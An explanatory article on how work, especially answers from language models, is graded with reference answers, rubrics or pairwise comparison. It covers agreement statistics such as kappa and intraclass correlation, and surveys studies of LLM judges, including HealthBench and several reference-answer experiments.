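# When to grade with a rubric instead of a reference answer

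## What are reference answers, rubrics and comparisons, and how do they produce scores?

Grading means judging the quality of a piece of work, usually by giving it a score or a rank. The work may be a student's essay, a counselling session, or an answer from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some work is easy to grade because the grade depends on a fact that is the same for every grader, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Researchers call such a fact ground truth. Most advice, argument and writing has no ground truth, or has one that covers only part of what makes the work good, so the grader needs some other standard.

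Graders commonly use one of three methods. They can compare the work with a reference answer, which is an answer someone has already accepted as good or correct. They can score it with a rubric, which is a written set of criteria that often carry different weights. Or they can compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. When graders make many of these choices and derive a ranking from them, the method is called comparative judgement.

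Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to tell students what good work looks like and to mark it consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI researchers adopted them. The purpose is still to turn an unspoken sense of quality into explicit criteria that different graders can apply in the same way, but now a language model often produces both the work and the grade.

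### One question, graded three ways

Suppose a student writes that they can't sleep before exams and asks what to do. Reply A is: "Go to bed at the same time every night and leave your phone in another room. If that doesn't work, take one of your mother's sleeping pills." Reply B is: "Lots of people sleep badly before exams. What worries you most about this one?"

Before Reply A can be graded against a reference answer, someone has to supply one, such as "Keep a regular bedtime, avoid coffee after lunch, and talk to someone about your worries." The grader then looks for shared meaning. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a common automated version, in which a language model reads the question, the reply and the reference answer and gives 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. The score is then divided by 4 to put it between 0 and 1. The software does this twice,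 with the texts in different orders, and averages the results, because a text's position can affect the model's score. Reply A includes the regular bedtime but not the advice about coffee or worries, so two verdicts of "partial" would give it 0.5. The tip about the phone is sensible but earns nothing because the reference answer doesn't contain it. The grader decides how much the sleeping pills should lower the score.

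A rubric for the same question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practical step that helps with sleep | 5 | yes | no |
| Responds to the worry about the exam | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses plain words | 2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends medicine prescribed for someone else | −4 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.3** | **0.5** |

The usual formula, which Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) set out in *ExecRubrics*, is:

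score = (points for criteria met − penalties) ÷ total positive points

Reply A earns 5 and 2, loses 4, and could have earned 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so its score is (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. The denominator leaves out the penalty, so a perfect reply scores 1. A bad enough reply can score below 0. For example, one that used plain words, recommended the pills and did nothing else would get (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading program, raises negative scores to 0. It also allows criteria with more than two outcomes, so if "partly practical" is worth half, it earns 2.5 of the 5 points.

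Because the formula is a plain sum, Reply A still gets 0.3 for its bedtime tip and plain words, even though it contains advice that could hurt someone. Dhole and colleagues object that real standards contain conditions and overrides, such as a rule that dangerous advice cancels everything else, and that a weighted checklist cannot express them. They propose translating rubrics into short computer programs that can.

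In a side-by-side comparison, the grader reads both replies and picks one, without needing a model answer or a list. Here they would probably pick Reply B, which is thin but harmless. A single choice shows which reply the grader prefers but not by how much, and graders must compare many pairs to produce scores. The simplest score is the share of comparisons a reply wins, but researchers more often fit a statistical model to the wins and losses. The method also requires a second answer, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that some open-ended work doesn't have one available.

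Here the rubric and the comparison favour the same reply, but only because of the rubric's weights. If the rubric's author had set the penalty at 1 instead of 4, Reply A would have scored 0.6 and won. Under either method, someone has to decide how bad the pills are. A rubric puts that decision in writing, where other people can dispute it, whereas a comparison leaves it unstated.

### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

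The rubric in the table is atomic, meaning that each item is small and answered yes or no. Rubrics can also be much coarser. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, for instance from 1 ("useless or harmful") to 5 ("safe, practical and kind"). An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately, so a reply might get 4 for practicality, 2 for empathy and 1 for safety. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide for teachers, gives a typical example for essays, which rates thesis, analysis, organisation, evidence and mechanics from "needs improvement" to "exceptional". The grader adds up the scores, weighting them if some dimensions matter more. The guide warns that an analytic rubric takes longer to write and use than a holistic one, but recommends it because it shows students what to improve.

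AI testing uses all of these. In their survey, Chen and colleagues give MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, as the example of holistic grading; G-Eval, a method for grading generated text, as the example of analytic grading; and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria, as the example of atomic grading. Atomic grading is also used outside AI testing. Rao and Callison-Burch test their software on 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, which people had graded on a total of 27 yes-or-no criteria across the four questions.

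Definitions of "rubric" vary somewhat. In strict educational usage, a yes-or-no list is a checklist, and a rubric must also describe what work looks like at each level of quality. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of true rubrics. Any kind of rubric can cover the finished work or the steps that led to it, and grading the steps is called process-level assessment.

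### The grader and the standard are separate choices

The choice of grader is separate from the choice of grading standard. The grader can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to grade. Either can use a rubric, a reference answer or neither. "Human grading" and "rubric grading" are therefore compatible, though people often talk about them as if they were alternatives.

A grader can also use a reference answer and a rubric together. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, gives its LLM judge the exam question, an expert's model solution and a rubric with ten dimensions, including whether the result is correct and how well the writer applies the law to the facts. Human reviewers grade with the same rubric, so any difference between their grades and the judge's comes from the graders.

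Two graders using the same rubric can give very different scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges apply the same 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports by three AI research tools. OpenAI's tool scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, but both judges ranked the three tools in the same order. So a rubric score means little unless the reader knows who gave it, and the order of one grader's scores can be more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

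### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same score. Validity is how well the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes two kinds of error, random and systematic, from measurement theory. Random errors, such as a tired marker's slips, make scores unreliable. Systematic errors make scores less valid without making them less reliable. For example, a marker who always adds a point for length will give an answer the same wrong score each time.

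A rubric can contain such an error. Without the line about medicine in the table above, Reply A would get 0.7. Every grader who uses the shortened rubric may well agree on that score, but it would still be a poor measure of how good the advice is.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is consistent but misses meaningful changes to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges correctly kept their verdict about 95% of the time when an edit changed only the claim's wording or length. But when an edit changed how far the claim overreached, so that the verdict should have changed, they changed it only 32% of the time.

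Side-by-side grading has the same weakness. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave judge models each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first-placed answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from this by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 12, yet both gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again. Both are cheap models from 2025, and several stronger ones in the study had almost no position bias.

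Clearer criteria can make LLM judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found the criteria on which five LLM judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but came no closer to the human experts. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

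Grades can also be valid without being reliable, at least when they are averaged. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were on average 6.47 points apart. A single grade is therefore unreliable, but the mean of all 23 could still be a fair measure, because averaging cancels out random errors, though not errors that all the graders share.

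### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, but it is easy to inflate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Luck inflates it as well. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that people who merely guess will sometimes guess alike, and developed Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

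kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders check 100 items and agree on 80 of them, and each says "met" 75% of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "met" on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of items and both would say "unmet" on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 62.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. This means the graders' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The two judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared had similar results, agreeing on 78.5% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.53.

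Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether 100 edited texts had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was zero. That doesn't make them bad graders, since there was almost nothing for them to tell apart. It therefore helps to see both percent agreement and kappa.

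The two numbers should also cover the same items. Norman and colleagues warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which likely explains much of the rest.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is too harsh for scores on a scale. Two graders who give an essay 4 and 5 agree more closely than two who give it 1 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. On four criteria with ordered levels, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the expected label only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step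 85% to 93% of the time. For one of these criteria, how natural a chatbot sounds, QWK was 0.72, which is fairly good agreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work and not from the graders or chance. An ICC of 0.80 means that 80% of the variation reflects real differences between the pieces of work. The ICC is higher for the average of several graders than for a single grader, so a report should specify which it gives. It also depends on the sample. The same careful graders will get a lower ICC on uniformly good essays than on essays of mixed quality, because the good essays differ less from each other.

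Rank correlation measures whether two graders put the work in the same order. It runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), and Spearman's is the best-known version. It suits a contest or a league table, where only the order counts, but it doesn't measure differences in strictness. A grader who gives everyone three points less than a colleague does still has a perfect rank correlation with that colleague. Nagl and colleagues therefore also report the average gap in points and a kappa for the pass/fail decision, which matters most to a law student.

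None of these statistics has a natural passing score, so a judge's agreement with people is often compared with how well people agree with each other on the same task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts grade the same items, calculated kappa for each of the ten pairs of experts, and compared the LLM judge's kappa with the range of those values. If experts have a kappa of only 0.6 with one another, a judge that has a kappa of 0.6 with them is about as consistent with them as another expert would be.

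## When does a reference answer help a grader, and when does it mislead?

A reference answer is one of the acceptable answers to a question. Comparing a reply with it measures how close the reply is to that one answer, but the grader wants to know whether the reply is acceptable. The comparison works for "In what year did the Second World War end?" because every right reply gives 1945 and only the wording differs. It can mislead a grader when the question comes from the student who can't sleep before exams. A reply that suggested breathing exercises and putting the books away by nine would be good advice, but it would have nothing in common with the earlier reference answer about bedtimes, coffee and talking to someone.

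When a question has many good answers, a good reply may match little of the reference. Suppose there are n equally good tips for sleeping before an exam, and the reference and the reply each contain three of them, picked at random. On average, the reply will match 3/n of the reference. That is 100% if only three good tips exist, 75% if there are four, and 30% if there are ten. With ten tips, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 35 of them include none of the reference's tips, so 29% of replies would share nothing with the reference despite being just as good.

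A rubric avoids this problem because it describes the acceptable answers instead of giving an example of one. Breathing exercises and a regular bedtime both meet the criterion "gives a practical step that helps with sleep". The description may be bad, as it was in the rubric without the line about medicine, but a reply doesn't lose marks just for differing from an example.

A bad reply can also closely match a good reference. If the reference says "avoid coffee after lunch" and the reply says "have coffee after lunch", only one word differs, but the advice is the opposite. The reference itself may also be wrong or mediocre, and a grader who trusts it will then mark down better replies, even on a question with only one right answer.

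### Questions with one right answer

References work best where the answer is a fact or a calculation. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programs check the answers to reasoning problems against a reference. It included only questions whose answer is a number, an algebraic expression, a multiple-choice option or a short piece of text, and excluded proofs and open-ended questions. The best judge tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave the right verdict on 95.9% of 2,000 replies. It did best on multiple choice (99.2%) and numbers (98.0%), and less well on expressions (94.8%) and text (91.4%), which people can write in more ways. A program that used fixed rules instead of a language model managed 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on text, about the same as random guessing, since half the replies were correct.

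Factual questions can also have answers that are hard to match. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Badshah and Sajjad had three LLM judges compare replies with reference answers, using 100 questions from each of three collections. All three judges gave the same verdict on 86% to 96% of replies on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the answers are usually short, but on only 72% to 75% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The judges were also a little too strict on TruthfulQA. For example, a majority of them accepted 48% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, while a majority of the human graders accepted 55%. A judge that looks for resemblance to the reference would make this kind of mistake, but these were fairly weak models and may have misunderstood some answers.

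### Tasks with many good answers

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how a reference affects LLM judges across 11 kinds of instruction. Four people chose the better answer in each of 1,752 pairs of model answers without seeing a reference. LLM judges then chose with and without a reference written by a person. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reference raised agreement with people from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied passage and from 69.7% to 75.6% on extracting information from a text, but lowered it from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming.

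That is what one would expect if the number of good answers mattered, but other results from the same study don't fit. With a reference, this judge's agreement with people rose by 6.2 percentage points on open-ended writing, such as "Write a poem about tacos", and fell by 5 points on fact checking. Perhaps a reference poem still shows how long or how serious the answer should be. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each kind of task had only about 160 pairs on average. Across all tasks, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest judge did slightly worse with references, and Lyu and colleagues suspect that it wasn't capable enough to use them.

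*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely GPT-4's scores followed human scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. Adding a human-written reference raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41 for translations but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.18 for story endings. For a smaller judge that the researchers had trained for grading, the correlation on story endings fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Good translations of a sentence tend to be alike, while a story can end in many ways. The references were accordingly much more similar to the translations being graded, which scored 65 for similarity, than to the story endings, which scored 13. Similarity didn't fully predict whether a reference would help, because written descriptions of data scored 59 and the reference made almost no difference to how closely their grades followed human scores.

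One of their examples shows how a reasonable reference can mislead. The instruction was to put the words "Happy, Joyful" in the correct word group. One answer was "Happy -> Emotions" and the other was "Emotions", which people preferred because it covers both words. The reference was GPT-4's own answer, that the words are synonyms, which is true but groups them in a different way. The judge criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and picked the worse one, "Happy -> Emotions".

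Zhang and colleagues propose having a model improve the reply itself and using the improved version as the reference, so that the reply and the reference take the same approach. In this example the new reference was "Emotions", and the judge chose correctly. For story endings, the method gave a correlation of 0.25, far better than with the human reference but barely better than with no reference (0.24).

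### The best evidence for references

References look most useful in a larger and more recent experiment. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 LLM judges 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets and counted how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred. The judges did so 73.7% of the time on average with the researchers' own prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference and explicit instructions on how to use it. Agreement between the judges also rose, from 76.6% of pairs to 81.4%.

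The instructions for using the reference mattered a lot. Two prompts from earlier studies included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it, and they reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, about two points more than the same studies' prompts without a reference. Under the new prompt, the judge had to check facts against the reference, work out how the reference fulfils the instruction, and discourage anything that goes beyond it. Shi and colleagues also tried asking only which answer was more similar to the reference. This gave 77.7%, so these judges did fairly well by measuring similarity alone. But when GPT-4o, a stronger model, was the judge and wrote its own references, asking about similarity gave a worse result than using no reference (84.6% against 86.8%), while the fuller instructions gave 87.6%.

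These results don't show that a reference is better than a rubric. The prompts without a reference contained only general advice, such as to follow the instruction, get facts right and be brief. None had a rubric written for the particular task. The closest setup, in which each judge wrote its own criteria and reference before choosing, scored 74.6%.

Much of the benefit probably came from knowledge the judges lacked. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the 11 judges, wrote the references in the main experiment. Compared with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, Mistral 7B gained 8.4 points and Llama 3 8B gained 5.2. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the strongest judges, gained only 0.3, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost 0.9. These models all date from 2024. A judge used in late 2026 would usually be much stronger and would likely gain little from a reference it could have written itself.

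The choice of tasks may have helped too. Shi and colleagues took some of their pairs from the *HREF* collection but left out brainstorming and questions asked without a supplied passage, partly because these are more subjective. Those are also two of the tasks on which the reference had made Llama 3.1 70B agree less with people. For summaries, the researchers used only pairs on which the human graders agreed completely.

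Using several references to cover more of the possible good answers helped slightly when the judge saw them separately. On four of the datasets, having the judge decide separately with different references and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9%. Showing the judge three references together and asking which answer best matched any of them gave 74.8%, compared with 77.0% when it was asked about similarity to a single reference. A few references may still cover only a small part of what is acceptable, and more text can confuse a judge.

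### When the grader can see the source

A grader checking a summary can compare it with the original article. It seems sensible to provide a good reference summary as well, but this can backfire. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 310 news summaries. People had already labelled the sentences, about half of which contained an error. The judge saw each summary under four conditions:

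| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it did not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5.

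Giving the judge the article raised its precision in flagging faulty sentences from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference, a sound summary of the same article written by a person, lowered precision to 0.579, which undid 82% of the gain. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the faulty sentences, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct ones.

Kumar and colleagues think this happened because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. If a summary includes a detail that is in the article but not in the reference, the judge calls it an error. They also suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this.

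The same judge did better with a reference on questions with one correct answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no reference or background material, 0.852 with background material alone, and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Adding the reference to the background material raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct reply repeats the reference and is easy to accept. But the judge also caught 88% of wrong answers with the reference, compared with 85% with the background material.

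Each of these results comes from one judge and one collection of texts, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Repeating the runs gave nearly the same numbers. The contrast between summaries and short answers is good evidence that the number of acceptable answers matters, although the two differ in other ways too.

Shi and colleagues found a gain of 3.5 points from references on summaries, but their judges were choosing the better of two. If a reference makes a judge too harsh, the judge will be too harsh on both, and much of the error cancels out. When a judge has to find errors in a single summary, every error it wrongly reports lowers its accuracy. The instructions in Shi and colleagues' dataset also specified things like length and focus, which leaves fewer ways to write a good summary.

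### References for stories, speeches and contracts

Longer writing gives the most mixed results. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, built a test of Chinese writing in 12 genres, with mostly professional texts as references. On 300 of its tasks, they had two LLM judges grade the work with and without the reference, and measured how well the average scores of the models being tested matched human scores. Each judge used a basic prompt, a detailed rubric, and a method called Tree-of-Writing, which scores qualities such as language and logic separately and combines them with weights chosen for each task. The numbers are Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

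| Judge and method | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, basic prompt | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini, basic prompt | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Removing the reference hurt both rubric setups but greatly helped Gemini with the basic prompt. These correlations are very imprecise because they seem to rest on only nine writing models. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.70 could easily come from a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. The small differences in the table therefore mean little, and even the large ones need to be replicated.

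Feng and colleagues don't explain Gemini's result, but the basic prompt may have left it unclear how the reference should affect the score. In Tree-of-Writing, by contrast, most scores from 1 to 4 mean worse than the reference, 5 to 7 comparable and 8 to 10 better. The reference is then a standard for quality but not for content, so a story with a completely different plot can still get a 9. This would also explain why a rubric and a reference worked better together than the rubric alone. The judge got criteria from the rubric and an example of the expected quality from the reference.

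### Wrong and mediocre references

Even careful collections contain some weak references. For each task in *HoWToBench*, experts chose the best of four texts, one by a person and three by language models. They preferred a model's text in 137 of 1,302 cases (10.5%), and the researchers replaced the human text with it. The human texts came from writing websites and had already passed a quality check, so an ordinary file of old reference answers may well be worse.

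Having a model write the references doesn't reliably solve this. When DeepSeek was the judge, references by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3-mini gave better results than the human ones under all three methods, while DeepSeek's own references gave the worst. When Gemini judged with a rubric, human references were clearly best. Lyu and colleagues also found that human references helped LLM judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's did, even though the same judges strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with human ones. A reference can apparently help a judge that wouldn't have picked it as the best answer.

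Mediocre references may do little harm if the judge is good. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B as a judge was right 83.2% of the time without a reference, 85.6% with references by GPT-4o, and 83.4% with references by Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model. On average, the Tulu references made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy.

Improving a few poor references helped somewhat. The researchers chose 23 cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, and an expert rewrote the references without seeing the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 319 difficult pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs. Its score could not have fallen, because it had got all 23 cases wrong, but three other judges also improved by just under 2 points.

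A wrong reference is more serious than a mediocre one. If 5% of the answers in an exam's answer key are wrong and the grader trusts the key, a student who gets everything right will score only 95%, and one who makes the same mistakes as the key will score higher. Relying on an LLM judge to notice such errors would be risky. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test with source texts, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the passages from a different question. The model failed to disregard the irrelevant text and reported 20.9 false errors per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no passages and 7.5 when it had the right ones.

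Even without a reference, a grader may be misled by an answer it makes up. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and compare the reply with that. This is only a guess, because the two prompts also differed in wording. Human graders with a favourite answer in mind could easily do the same.

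### When a reference is the better standard

A reference answer is a better standard than a rubric when good answers closely resemble each other. A simple test is to have two competent people answer the question independently. If a grader using one answer as the reference would mark the other down, good answers vary too much for a single reference, and a rubric is safer. Calculations, facts, extraction from a text and most translation should pass this test, while advice, stories and brainstorming usually won't.

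Someone also needs to check that the reference is correct and at least as good as the work it will be used to grade. The prompt that worked best for Shi and colleagues discouraged content that went beyond the reference. That makes sense for a short factual answer, but it would penalise an essay for having a better idea. For open-ended work, it is better to tell the grader to use the reference to check facts or judge the level of quality, and that a different or better answer is welcome.

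References are most useful to graders who couldn't have answered the question themselves, such as a small language model or a marker from another field. They are less useful to experts. If the grader can check the work against a source text and there are many acceptable ways to write it, as with news summaries, the source alone is probably better.

Many assignments have some parts with one right answer and others with several acceptable ones. A history essay may include dates that are right or wrong and an argument that can be made in several ways, so a grader can use a reference for the dates and a rubric for the argument. Splitting the reference into separate claims makes this easier, but a rubric derived from a reference answer can be just as narrow as that answer.

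## Where does the standard come from when no correct answer exists?

People say a task has no correct answer when many answers are right, when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when a true answer exists but nobody can check it yet. A rubric can help in all three situations, but in different ways.

The student who can't sleep before exams asked a question with many right answers. A rubric can separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, but it gives the same score to any two replies that meet every criterion. A grader who wants to know which is better needs more criteria or a side-by-side comparison.

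Suppose two school counsellors disagree about what the student needs. One would give a practical tip straight away, as Reply A did, and the other would first ask about the worry, as Reply B did. A rubric can record either view, or a compromise, so that every grader applies the same standard, but it can't show which counsellor is right. Even if graders apply it consistently, a high score only means that the reply is good according to whoever wrote the rubric.

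A grader can't yet tell whether a forecast of next year's unemployment rate is right, but can check whether the forecaster looked at past rates, considered contrary evidence and gave a range. These are signs of careful work, though careful forecasts can still miss. Once the figure comes out, researchers can test whether the forecasts with high rubric scores were closer to it and change the rubric if they weren't, but they may never have a test like that for the counsellors' disagreement.

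In all three situations, someone has to choose the criteria. In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether their criteria draw on the requirements of the task, the behaviour seen in actual answers, or outside knowledge such as laws and professional guidelines. It also matters who writes the criteria. Experts can write them, someone can break a reference answer into criteria, or a language model can generate them from the question.

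### Criteria written by experts

The best-known example of expert criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. Liu and Liu (2025) report in *Dissecting HealthBench* that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written answers to medical questions. Each answer had between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

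Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score follows the formula from the earlier example, except that negative scores count as 0. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a conversation about a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding despite treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria are:

- tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences (10 points)
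- never tells the user to call for help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (7)
- recommends a specific dose of clotting factor (8)

Their company's medical assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which counts as 0. If it had told the user to call for help at the end of the reply, it would have avoided the penalty and scored 7/25 = 0.28. If it had said so at the start, it would have scored 17/25 = 0.68.

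Both the points and the wording therefore reflect the physicians' judgement about urgency. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing medical test, criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another, and for not linking the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. Its own rubrics come from clinical guidelines. That makes the source of each criterion easier to check, but the approach only works where a guideline covers the question.

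The language model GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench replies one criterion at a time. To test it, OpenAI had physicians grade replies on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each case was one reply and one criterion, and 94% of cases were graded by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

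Differences in physicians' overall strictness explain little of this disagreement. They accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in grades but less than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in grades to individual cases and chance. That figure includes real differences between replies that met a criterion and replies that didn't, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

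In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether information was missing or medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% where only medical knowledge was uncertain, and 28.0% where information was missing or the question was ambiguous. So physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles a medical question well even when nobody knows the answer. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

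All these figures measure how often physicians agree on whether a reply meets a given criterion. They don't show how often physicians would disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric or how many points each deserves, as the two counsellors did.

### Criteria taken from a reference answer

A reference answer can supply criteria even where it would be too narrow to grade against directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two uses by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote several replies to each health question, a judge scored them, and the training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained copies of the model with different scoring methods on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

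| What the judge used to score replies from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Grading replies with a rubric made from the reference worked better than comparing them with the reference directly. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference had almost no advantage over direct comparison, so the knowledge in the reference mattered as well as the rubric format. The difference between the model's rubrics and the physicians' is too small to mean much. In another of the paper's experiments, rubrics that the same model wrote from references gave 37.2%.

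HealthBench probably favours models trained with rubrics somewhat, because it scores replies with rubrics. But in a separate science experiment, a rubric-trained model also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice test than one trained on the judge's overall impression.

Two of the rubrics show how a reference can change when a model turns it into criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and the reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. The rubric makes this an "essential" criterion worth 5 points, so a reply that recommends a different dose loses those points even if a doctor would accept it. In the other example, the reference is one sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The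 model supplied the other six from the question and its own knowledge, and nothing in the reference confirms them.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts to set the standard. This test for Microsoft measures how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Its harder part has 120 questions that call for professional analysis, and experts broke the answers into 5,414 yes-or-no claims, about 45 per question. Some rubric authors worked from the reference answer and others wrote claims independently of it, so that the rubrics wouldn't all depend on one method. Three LLM judges then vote on whether an AI system's answer states each claim. The judges don't see the source files, because the experts have already checked the claims against those files.

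The experts reliably wrote good answers but needed several attempts to turn them into good claims. Their drafts contained duplicates, claims that combined two facts, ambiguous or very broad claims, and claims that only restated the question. A system's score is the share of the experts' claims that its answer states, so nothing else in the answer affects the score, including false statements and correct insights that the experts didn't think of.

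### Criteria written by a language model

Expert criteria are expensive, so many researchers have a language model write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs came from existing collections in which people had marked the answer they preferred (*Rubricon*, 2026), and experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for them using only the instructions. Even the best models' criteria led to considerably worse choices between answers than the experts' criteria did.

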